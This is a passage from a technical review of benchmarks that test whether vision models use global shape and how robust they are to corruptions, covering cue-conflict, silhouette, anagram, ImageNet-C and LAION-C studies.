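This test is also limited because it counts local shape as "shape". Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNet-33, which uses only 33-pixel windows, on repainted ImageNet pictures. On similar pictures, its top five labels included the right one 48.9% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50 trained the same way. A window that small can't contain the layout of a whole animal, so repainting evidently leaves a lot of useful local shape. The same training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, but part of that increase could come from better use of local shapes such as ears and paws.

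A narrower form of the original claim still holds. When images had the contours of one class and the surface texture of another, the convolutional networks of 2018 mostly classified them by texture, while people mostly went by the contours. The 74-point gap between ResNet-50 and people is probably too large for the icons and the background to explain completely. But the gap measures a preference between conflicting cues, and doesn't show that networks need texture to recognise ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 lost only about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was suppressed in such photographs.

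Cue-conflict tests are therefore most useful for comparing preferences, for instance before and after a change in training. The tester should report both the shape bias and the share of all pictures for which the classifier gave the shape answer, and include a version of the test with the background masked.

### Silhouettes and broken outlines

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) put the conflicting texture only inside the object. They filled 40 silhouettes with the surface texture of something else and tested VGG-19 on them. Its top prediction matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31.

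All five shape matches were manufactured objects. For manufactured objects, the shape's class ranked 87th on average among the 1,000 classes, and the texture's class ranked 250th. For animals, the shape's class ranked 331st and the texture's class ranked 65th. Baker and colleagues suggest that a sofa can have almost any pattern, while a leopard's fur varies little and its outline changes with its pose. If a test used only animals, the same network would seem to rely much more on texture.

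A network may also have learned shape information that other cues overshadow. The researchers call this the latency problem. To address it, they removed as much of the competing texture as they could. The table shows how often VGG-19's top five labels included the correct one.

| Pictures | Right label in top five |
|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
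| Red silhouettes on white | 9 of 40 |
| White silhouettes on black | 7 of 40 |

The last three rows show the same 40 shapes, so the large differences between them come from colour. A tester who used only the white silhouettes would conclude that VGG-19 could hardly use contours. The failures on glass figurines and outline drawings are weak evidence because these pictures also look unlike the training photographs. VGG-19 often labelled the outline drawings "envelope", presumably because they consisted of thin black lines on white.

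Baker and colleagues then altered six black silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. In one version, they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local contours. In the other, they kept the overall shape but made the outline jagged. People saw each shape for one second and wrote down what it was.

| | VGG-19, top five | People |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Jagged outline | 0 of 6 | 92% |

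The researchers conclude that the networks use local contours but have no access to global shape. The opposite results for people and VGG-19 are more informative than a low score on either version alone, because a network that was simply bad at classifying altered silhouettes should have failed on both versions. Icons also can't have biased people's answers, because participants had none to click.

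But six shapes is a small sample, and the jagged teeth added misleading detail as well as removing smooth contours. VGG-19 often labelled these shapes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs. The rearranged silhouettes don't have that problem, but VGG-19 gave the right class 2.3 times as much probability on average when the parts were in order than when they were rearranged. Both the layout and the cuts could contribute to that difference, so the claim of "no access" is stronger than the experiment supports.

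In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut each silhouette once across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves, so that an animal's front legs might end up below its tail. This leaves nearly all of the contour intact, since the only join is at the waist. YFile, York University's news site, reports their conclusion that convolutional networks, unlike people, don't recognize objects by the configuration of their parts. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip doesn't change symmetric shapes, and that black-and-white silhouettes can obscure subtle differences in configuration.

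Silhouettes are a good follow-up to a noise test when colour or a bold texture might explain the remaining accuracy. The tester should use several fill colours and first check that the classifier recognises the intact silhouettes. If it doesn't, rearranging them won't show whether it relies on global shape.

### Picking out the intact picture

A classifier can give the right label to both an owl and a jumble of owl parts even when its internal representations distinguish them. *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests for such internal differences with the Disrupted Structure Testbench, which contains 2,400 ImageNet photographs and two disrupted versions of each.

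To make each disrupted version, an algorithm starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of the photograph. Since these matrices don't record position, the result has similar feathers, edges and small parts in a different arrangement. Unlike a patch shuffle, this method leaves no grid of seams, but it doesn't copy the original parts exactly.

The network turns the photograph and its two disrupted versions into vectors, or lists of numbers, in its final layer. The test then measures the cosine distance between each pair of vectors, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. The network's choice is the picture whose vector has the largest average distance from the other two.

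Suppose the photograph is 0.40 from the first disrupted version and 0.38 from the second, and the two versions are 0.20 apart. The average distance to the other two images is 0.39 for the photograph, 0.30 for the first version and 0.29 for the second. The network passes because the photograph has the largest average. Random choice would pick the photograph a third of the time.

Thirty-two people did the same task. They saw the three pictures together for 800 milliseconds and picked the most different one, without any hint about what to look for.

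| | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder | 93.7% |
| People | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted pictures | 52.6% |

Training a ResNet-50 on repainted pictures greatly increases its shape bias, but the resulting network was worse than a standard ResNet-50 at detecting a broken layout. Wen and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the output of a network trained on repainted pictures. In a picture of an owl, these pixels were concentrated around the eye. Networks can evidently learn to ignore texture by using robust local features, without relying more on global shape.

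Transformers trained on labelled pictures had no significant advantage over convolutional networks. The masked autoencoder also used a transformer, but it learned by reconstructing hidden patches of pictures, which requires relating a missing area to its surroundings. The type of training therefore seems to matter more than the architecture.

The masked autoencoder may beat people on this test without having a better sense of shape. Two of the three pictures are synthetic, so a network could pass by detecting faint traces of the synthesis, and one trained to reconstruct pixels might be especially sensitive to them. The synthesis algorithm also matches Gram matrices from a VGG network, so networks with similar features may represent the three pictures in unusually similar ways. Comparing two intact photographs with one disrupted version would help check whether a network relies on traces of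 the synthesis, though it could still pick out the only synthetic picture.

The test needs only the network's vectors, so it is useful for models that have no classifier. It shows whether a change in layout affects the representation, but the tester still needs a swap test or an object-naming task to find out whether the change affects the label.

### The same pieces, two different animals

Doshi and colleagues built pairs of pictures, using the same 16 square pieces for both pictures in a pair. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

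They made these visual anagrams with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from noise and gradually removing it. At each step, the model predicted which noise to remove to make the picture look more like the first animal. It then made a second prediction for the rearranged picture and the second animal. The researchers put the second prediction back into the original order and added it to the first, so each step improved both animals. The final pictures were 256 pixels wide, divided into a 4×4 grid of 64-pixel pieces.

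A model must choose among nine animals and gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. For N pairs, the configural shape score is

CSS = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) = y_i and f(x′_i) = y′_i]

Here x_i and x′_i are the two pictures, y_i and y′_i are their correct labels, and f is the classifier. The term 1[…] is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Two independent guesses would both be right 1/9 × 1/9 of the time, so chance accuracy is 1/81, or 1.2%.

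Requiring both answers to be correct matters because a classifier that ignores the arrangement gives both pictures the same label. It might label both pictures "wolf" in every pair of a wolf and an elephant, in which case it would be right on half the pictures but score zero on the pairs.

The table shows results for some of the 86 models. DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text.

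| Model | Pairs named correctly, out of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | 4 | 5.5% |

The two ViT-B/16 models have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% for SigLIP and 76.4% for the other), so the 54-point difference could not have been predicted from accuracy. With 72 pairs, the 95% interval for each score is about ±10 points, which is narrow enough for this comparison but too wide to rank models with close scores.

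The highest-scoring models performed nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and chose from nine icons. The objection about icons in the cue-conflict test may therefore apply here too.

### Why anagrams are less ambiguous than a shuffle

After a plain patch shuffle, a correct answer usually means that local cues were sufficient, and a wrong one could come from the lost layout, the seams or damaged parts. In a visual anagram, the same pieces depict a different object in each of two arrangements, and a diffusion model generates them to fit together in both. A classifier that identifies both objects must have used something that changed when the pieces moved. A high score is therefore direct evidence that the classifier can use arrangement, which a plain shuffle can't provide.

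A low score is more ambiguous, because the pictures are paintings in black on a grey background, and a classifier trained on photographs may not recognise animals in that style. If it gets most single pictures wrong in both arrangements, the test provides little evidence about whether it uses layout. Reporting single-picture accuracy next to the pair score would separate trouble with the style from a failure to use layout.

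New edges also appear where the pieces meet, and a model might recognise the animals from those joins. BagNets' scores of 1.4% to 5.5% suggest that joins visible in a window of up to 33 pixels aren't enough to do this. But an ear that spans two pieces could be larger than that window and still be only a part of the animal.

Cropping also made the two pictures in a pair differ slightly in content. The models received only the central 224×224 pixels, so a piece lost a strip when it was at the edge but not when it was in the middle. The BagNet scores suggest that this had little effect, but resizing the whole picture instead would avoid the problem.

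Doshi and colleagues also examined how far apart the relevant features were. In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through self-attention, so restricting attention shows which exchanges matter. DINOv2 divides the image into a 16×16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The researchers restricted attention in one layer at a time, allowing each patch to use either only nearby patches, up to one or two steps away, or only more distant ones.

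Limiting attention to nearby patches in the middle layers sharply reduced the anagram score. Limiting it to distant patches had little or no effect. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches. These results support the view that high-scoring models combine information across the picture, but "distant" begins at three patches, or 42 pixels, which can still fall within one 64-pixel piece. Raising this minimum distance to five patches or more would better test whether information from different pieces matters.

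The researchers also compared how models represent three kinds of pairs: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming the same animal, and different pieces forming different animals. In EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model trained on pictures and text, early layers gave similar vectors to pictures with the same pieces. By the last layers, shared pieces hardly mattered, and pictures of the same animal were the most similar. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar throughout.

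### When shape bias rises but the anagram score doesn't

Doshi and colleagues tested three methods that raise shape bias: training on repainted pictures, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. All three had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across the 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and the anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

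Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than standard ones when their pictures were shuffled. They may depend on larger local features, which the shuffle cuts through, or have narrower margins. This is a more likely explanation than greater use of shape, because their anagram scores did not rise, as they should have if the networks had become better at using the arrangement of a whole animal.

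The anagram score also correlated more closely with accuracy under several types of noise than shape bias did (0.81 compared with 0.62). This is some evidence that noise tests and anagrams measure related abilities. But models with larger and more varied training sets may do well on both, so the correlation isn't evidence that using global shape causes robustness to noise.

Anagrams test whether a model can use arrangement, but not whether it relies on arrangement to classify ordinary photographs. SigLIP could name both animals in 56 pairs and still identify most zebras by their stripes. A high anagram score and a large loss after a controlled region swap would together support the claim that a model can use arrangement and relies on it. If the score is high but the loss is small, other cues were probably enough to classify the photographs.

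Doshi and colleagues note that the diffusion model limits which shapes the anagrams can contain, that the dataset is fairly small, and that the test covers whole objects, not how models build objects from parts. The test also covers only nine animals, so its results don't directly apply to furniture or vehicles.

### Object-shaped openings in fogged glass

In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) hide an object in a picture of a fogged mirror. A clear opening in the fog follows the object's outline, dark areas and some internal edges. The viewer sees an unrelated scene through the opening, so the colours and textures inside the object come from that scene. The benchmark has 14,400 such pictures, made from 600 photographs in 100 categories.

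The researchers also tested each shape in black on plain grey. The table gives top-one accuracy, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as possible answers.

| Model | Photograph | Black shape on grey | Opening in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 91.0% | 65.1% | 23.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.8% | 55.4% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 91.0% | 32.2% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted pictures | 76.0% | 21.3% | 0.7% |
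| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 81.3% | 12.4% | 0.2% |

The models' ranking on black shapes is broadly consistent with the anagram results. SigLIP2 and DINOv2 did well, while the two ResNet-50s with special training did worse than the standard ResNet-50. This remained true after adjusting for their lower accuracy on photographs, with relative accuracies of 0.28 and 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the standard model. Vadaei and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

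In a matched series of pictures, most of DINOv2's loss of accuracy came before the unrelated scene was added. Its accuracy was 54.2% for the black shape in its place in the mirror, 15.0% with fog over plain grey, and 6.5% with the scene added. The much lower scores in the last column therefore don't show that the scene interfered with recognition. However, the fog stage changes contrast and appearance together.

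To test arrangement, the researchers cut the opening into tiles or bands and scrambled them, keeping its total area the same. DINOv2 ranked the right class an average of 223 places higher with the correct arrangement than with the scrambled versions. Its top answer was still usually wrong, so accuracy would have shown almost none of this effect.

A new classifier trained on DINOv2's vectors for the foggy pictures, with 100 categories, got 25.0% of the correct arrangements right but only 0.5% to 1.3% of the scrambled ones. DINOv2's vectors apparently contain shape information that its usual classifier doesn't fully use, which is an example of the latency problem. The low scores on scrambled arrangements are less surprising, because the new classifier was trained only on intact openings.

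People chose from ten options for 500 of these pictures. On the 498 for which both vision-language models also gave usable results, people were right 69.9% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 51.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.3%. So people had no general advantage over the models, even with misleading colours and textures inside the shape.

Vadaei and colleagues note that they used only one strength of fog, and that the scrambled openings matched the originals exactly in area but only roughly in other properties. They also note that each picture had only 3 to 11 human judgements, that some people may have taken part more than once, and that people and models received different prompts. These limits make the comparison between people and models less certain than the difference between correct and scrambled openings, which also held for the better-matched scrambles.

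### Animals made of patches or letters

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can combine scattered cues into a whole. Its 12 tasks include reading words hidden in the layout of a scene and recognising animals drawn with letters and symbols. The best of 11 models averaged 29.7%, compared with 66.4% for seven people.

Seven of the 12 tasks consist of reading words or phrases, and another requires recognising public figures, so the average doesn't measure global shape. The two tasks that come closer both start from the same collection of animal photographs and remove most of the natural texture. One uses sparse black and white patches, and the other uses text characters.

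| | Black and white patches | Text characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.9% | 0.9% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 88.2% | 0.0% |

People recognised animals made of patches and animals made of characters about equally well, but the models did not. GLM-5V-Turbo recognised more animals from patches than people did, yet failed on every animal made of characters. It described a cow made of characters as a portrait of a person. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on how the animals are drawn.

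Six models scored higher on the patches than on ordinary animal photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing texture may make the shape easier to isolate. Selection could also explain the result, because they removed patch pictures that were of poor quality or that people couldn't recognise. This left 306 of the 800 patch pictures, while the photograph score covers all 800 photographs. Comparing scores on the 306 pictures with scores on their source photographs would show whether selection explains the difference.

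The human figures are also approximate, since they come from only 35 answers per task. Pu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, tasks and conditions they tested. The newest GPT model they tested was GPT-5.5, so the results don't show how the GPT-6 generation would do. The large difference between patches and characters is a reason to test any newer model with both.

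## Using corruption benchmarks and knowing when they are out of date

Adding Gaussian noise at one σ tests a classifier on one kind of damage at one strength. A corruption benchmark repeats the test with many kinds of damage at several strengths. Everyone uses the same damaged pictures, so researchers can compare classifiers without building their own tests. But a good score shows that a classifier is accurate on unfamiliar pictures only if its training data contained nothing similar, and training data now often contains noisy and blurry pictures.

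### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 3.75 million pictures.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
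| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

They also supply one extra corruption per family, such as speckle noise, so that researchers can tune their methods without using the main 15.

The benchmark's code sets the strength of each corruption. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of that code with the σ values below. The last column uses the earlier rule to give, for a typical 224-pixel picture, the width of a light or dark stripe at the frequency where picture and noise have equal power.

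| Severity | σ, 0–1 scale | σ, 0–255 scale | Stripe width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.9 pixels |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 1.4 pixels |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 2.1 pixels |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 3.0 pixels |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 4.4 pixels |

The weakest noise hides almost nothing in a typical picture, because even the finest stripes are at least one pixel wide. Only the strongest two or three levels test whether a classifier can recognize images without fine detail, and even severity 5 leaves many parts of an animal visible.

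The noise level at each severity also depends on image size. For 32-pixel images such as those in CIFAR-10, the code uses σ from 0.04 to 0.10, so severity 5 there is weaker than severity 2 on full-size photographs.

Unlike Gaussian noise, shot noise is stronger in bright areas, because it imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor. At severity 5, before clipping, its standard deviation is about 0.41 for a mid-grey pixel and zero for a black one. Impulse noise, the third kind, sets between 3% and 27% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum.

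Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noisy ones also contain slight compression damage. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using these files instead of computing the corruptions in memory. Noise added in memory without this compression could give a slightly different score. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists each combination of corruption and severity as a separate dataset, so it is easy to test Gaussian noise alone.

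### Two ways to average the errors

Some corruptions are harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of pictures with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of pictures with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. For corruption c, with error rate E_s,c at severity s, the corruption error is

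CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A network can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all pictures, damaged or not. The relative version measures how much the error rises above the error on clean pictures:

relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_s,c − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet))

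The relative mCE is the relative corruption error averaged over the 15 corruptions. The next table gives real error rates for AlexNet and invented ones for two other networks.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| Older network | 30% | 75% | 42% |
| Newer network | 20% | 72% | 35% |

The older network's corruption errors are 75/88.6 = 84.7% for noise and 42/56.5 = 74.3% for brightness, an average of 79.5%. The newer network does better, with errors of 81.3% and 61.9%, an average of 71.6%.

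AlexNet's error rises by 45.1 points under noise and by 13.0 under altered brightness. The older network's error rises by 45 and 12 points. Dividing these by AlexNet's increases gives relative errors of 99.8% and 92.3%, or 96.0% on average. The newer network's error rises by 52 and 15 points, for an average relative error of 115.3%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes on every kind of picture but loses more accuracy when the picture is damaged.

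ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, with an mCE of 76.7%, far better than AlexNet's, but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the networks had become more accurate but that their robustness had barely changed.

Relative accuracy, the measure used for region swaps, gives a more favourable result for ResNet-50. Its corruption error of 80% on Gaussian noise means it classified about 29% of noisy pictures correctly, compared with 76% of clean ones, so its relative accuracy was 0.38, compared with 0.20 for AlexNet. ResNet-50 lost slightly more percentage points of accuracy, 47 compared with 45, but AlexNet was much less accurate on clean pictures to begin with. Relative mCE therefore tends to penalise accurate networks, because they have more accuracy to lose.

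Relative mCE is also sensitive to corruptions that hardly affect AlexNet. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a corruption error of 134% on JPEG-compressed images but a relative corruption error of 229%, which alone adds almost 9 points to the gap between its relative mCE and AlexNet's.

### What the average hides about noise

Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions that mean corruption error (mCE) averages over. If ResNet-50 made half as many mistakes on Gaussian noise, its mCE would fall by only 2.7 points. Many unrelated changes to a network could lower it by about as much.

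A network can get better at handling noise while its mCE gets worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich used an algorithm to estimate how much noise each picture contained and remove it before giving the picture to ResNet-50. The mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest the algorithm also removed subtle detail from pictures without noise, which cancelled the gains on noisy ones.

Averaging over severities also hides a difference that matters for global shape. Suppose two networks have these error rates under Gaussian noise:

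| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 30% | 40% | 62% | 88% | 95% | 63% |
| Network B | 55% | 58% | 62% | 67% | 73% | 63% |

Networks A and B have identical corruption errors, but their separate results at each severity differ. At severity 5, where most fine detail is gone, network B gets 27% of the pictures right and network A gets 5%, so network B is the better candidate for a classifier that can use coarse content.

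None of the 15 corruptions moves a large part of the object to a new place. Frosted glass blur comes closest, since it swaps pixels with neighbours up to about 4 pixels away. A network that ignored layout completely could therefore, in principle, achieve a low mCE, so a low mCE is no substitute for a region swap test.

### ImageNet-C-bar

Researchers were not supposed to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but avoiding the exact corruptions may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures overlaid with altered copies of themselves, then tested them on motion blur. Compared with a network trained on clean pictures, networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better, while those trained with colour changes did no better. None had trained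 on motion blur, but a picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues compared a network's final-layer vectors before and after each change, averaged over 100 pictures. This average difference, f, represents the change as a point in space. They then measured the distance from the average point for a corruption c to the nearest point among 100,000 sampled training changes a:

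distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

One study trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from the corruption to its training images was above 0.6, so networks usually did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training. Brightness was an exception.

They used the nearest training example instead of the average one because even rare examples of a corruption can be enough for a network to learn to handle it. In one experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

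Mintun and colleagues built a new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from ten corruptions that they selected from a pool of 30 to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new corruptions, although some still beat ordinary training. A large gain on ImageNet-C but a small one on ImageNet-C-bar suggests that the training images resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

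### Corruptions that take depth into account

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface, so its motion blur affects a nearby zebra and a distant hill equally. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. For fog, a pixel with original colour R at distance d becomes

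I = R · t + A · (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here A is the colour of the fog and β is its thickness. If β is 0.05 per metre, a zebra 2 metres away keeps 90% of its contrast and a tree 20 metres away keeps 37%.

ImageNet photographs have no depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with another network. Where a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they matched the severities by structural similarity, a score for how closely the corrupted picture resembles the original. They also added two kinds of noise that don't use depth. One imitates a camera in low light by darkening the picture before adding noise, and the other imitates a camera set to high sensitivity.

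These corruptions are more realistic, which helps predict how a classifier will perform in a camera, but they are less useful for isolating global shape. Fog that hides the background may make a nearby animal's outline easier to see, and a blur that leaves the animal in focus also leaves its coat texture intact.

### Corruption benchmarks for vision-language models

Benchmarks for vision-language models test how well a model answers questions about corrupted pictures. Erol describes MMRobustBench, which applies 14 corruptions to seven existing benchmarks, and reports only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. A high score on clean pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle corrupted ones well. The benchmark by Sui and colleagues, described earlier, also measures changes in confidence.

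These tests measure more than recognition. A model may recognise a blurred sheep but fail to read the number on its ear tag, or it may correctly guess that the grass is green without using the picture. A tester interested in global shape should ask the model to name the object and check how often it answers correctly with no picture.

Severity labels need checking too. Erol blurred 100 pictures that two small models had both answered correctly, and each model's accuracy fell by 3 points. Erol set the blur's standard deviation to 2 pixels and describes it as roughly severity 2 in ImageNet-C, which matches the setting for the extra Gaussian blur in the ImageNet-C code. But the filter covered only 5×5 pixels, which cut off the edges of the blur and reduced its effective standard deviation to about 1.3 pixels, closer to severity 1. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that these models are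 robust to blur.

### Current scores on ImageNet-C

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports recent mCE figures for ImageNet-C and its two successors. The scores are best compared within a single benchmark, because each benchmark has its own corruptions.

| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.7% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
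| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5% | 66.1% | 62.3% |
| AugMix | 72.8% | 74.8% | 70.3% |
| AugMix with the new method | 68.1% | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 53.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network, is at least 20 points better than the standard ResNet-50 on all three benchmarks, so its advantage isn't specific to the original 15 corruptions. But adding the new method to AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered pictures, improved the ImageNet-C score by 4.7 points while making the ImageNet-C-bar score slightly worse. Someone who looked only at ImageNet-C would have overestimated how widely the improvement applies.

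With the new method, ConvNeXt-base reached an mCE of 50.7% on ImageNet-C. AlexNet's average error over the 15 corruptions is 79%, so this corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 60%. The best ResNet-50 score on the leaderboard that Ecosyste.ms reproduces is 53.6%, from a 2020 paper. Networks of this kind still have plenty of room to improve.

Models with more training data score higher. Li and colleagues list 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, many of them trained on images from the web. Studies of such models often report accuracy or a failure rate instead of mCE, so it is hard to say which model holds the record.

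In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on six categories of altered pictures, including ImageNet-C. They measured each model's failure rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The largest DINOv2 model did best, with an average failure rate of 10.3% across all six categories. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many pictures did almost as well. More data evidently helps, but the choice of pictures and the size of the model also matter.

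Subtracting relative accuracy from 1 gives only an approximate failure rate, because relative accuracy also includes images the classifier gets right only after they are corrupted. In 684 comparisons by Zimmerli and colleagues, the approximation was 3.1 points too low on average.

### Why noise is no longer unfamiliar

Heavy Gaussian noise is out of distribution for a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs. It is much less likely to be out of distribution for a model trained on LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web with versions of 400 million and 2 billion pairs. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression.

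If a classifier was trained on pictures with similar corruptions, a good score on ImageNet-C may only reflect familiarity with them, as with the noise tests described earlier. The mixture experiment by Mintun and colleagues suggests that even a tiny share of noisy pictures could be enough to produce this familiarity. In a training set of 2 billion pictures, one in 100,000 is 20,000 pictures.

A benchmark can also be out of date because it is saturated, meaning that scores are too high or too close together to separate good models. Saturation is a different problem from overlap with the training data, because a benchmark that overlaps can still be difficult. Such a benchmark ranks models but doesn't measure how they handle something new. Li and colleagues found both problems in a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, where the scores of current models had levelled off.

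### The six distortions in LAION-C

LAION-C uses the six artificial distortions mentioned earlier to avoid overlap with web pictures. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, producing 131,040 pictures.

| Distortion | What it does | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with part of another picture that has a similar average colour | tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
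| Glitched | shifts areas sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 areas shifted by 8% of the width, to 20 areas shifted by 200% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | covers it with 16×16-pixel pieces of other pictures | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
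| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of the cells in a 14×14 grid | changes of 50, to changes of 150–255 |

The paper's text describes the mosaic setting as the number of tiles per side, but it is labeled "tile size" in the table. Accuracy falls as the setting increases, so it is almost certainly the tile width in pixels.

The mosaic and glitched distortions are the most relevant to global shape. A mosaic keeps the coarse arrangement of colours but replaces the texture and local shape with misleading detail, so it resembles a strong noise test. The glitched distortion moves areas of the picture out of place, like a region swap. But it also shifts the colour channels and draws lines, and no control applies these two changes without moving anything, so a low score could come from any of the three.

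### How far LAION-C is from the training data

To check that their distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A trained network, in this case CLIP's image encoder, turns every picture in two collections into a vector. The FID compares the two sets of vectors by their means μ and covariances C, which describe how the numbers in the vectors vary together:

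FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

It is zero when the means and covariances match. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but the distance of 40 can't all come from noise and blur, because even uncorrupted ImageNet photographs differ from web pictures. Also reporting the distance for the uncorrupted photographs would show how much each benchmark's corruptions add.

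The FID also compares collections as a whole, so a few thousand photo mosaics or examples of glitch art among 2 billion pictures would hardly change it. Mintun and colleagues found that the distance between averages predicted error poorly, for this reason. Searching for the training pictures nearest to each distortion would be a more direct check.

The same models did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, which is further evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to them. But a distortion can also be hard because it destroys information, so this evidence depends on showing that the pictures are still recognisable.

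### People and models on LAION-C

The comparison covered 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 distorted pictures, for 11,400 human trials. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Nobody saw these six distortions during practice.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models with individually reported results, and the model that achieves it varies by row. Chance accuracy is about 6%.

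| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and did far better on the others. Across all six, the best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best people. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, because only a few years earlier people had been far better than models on unfamiliar distortions.

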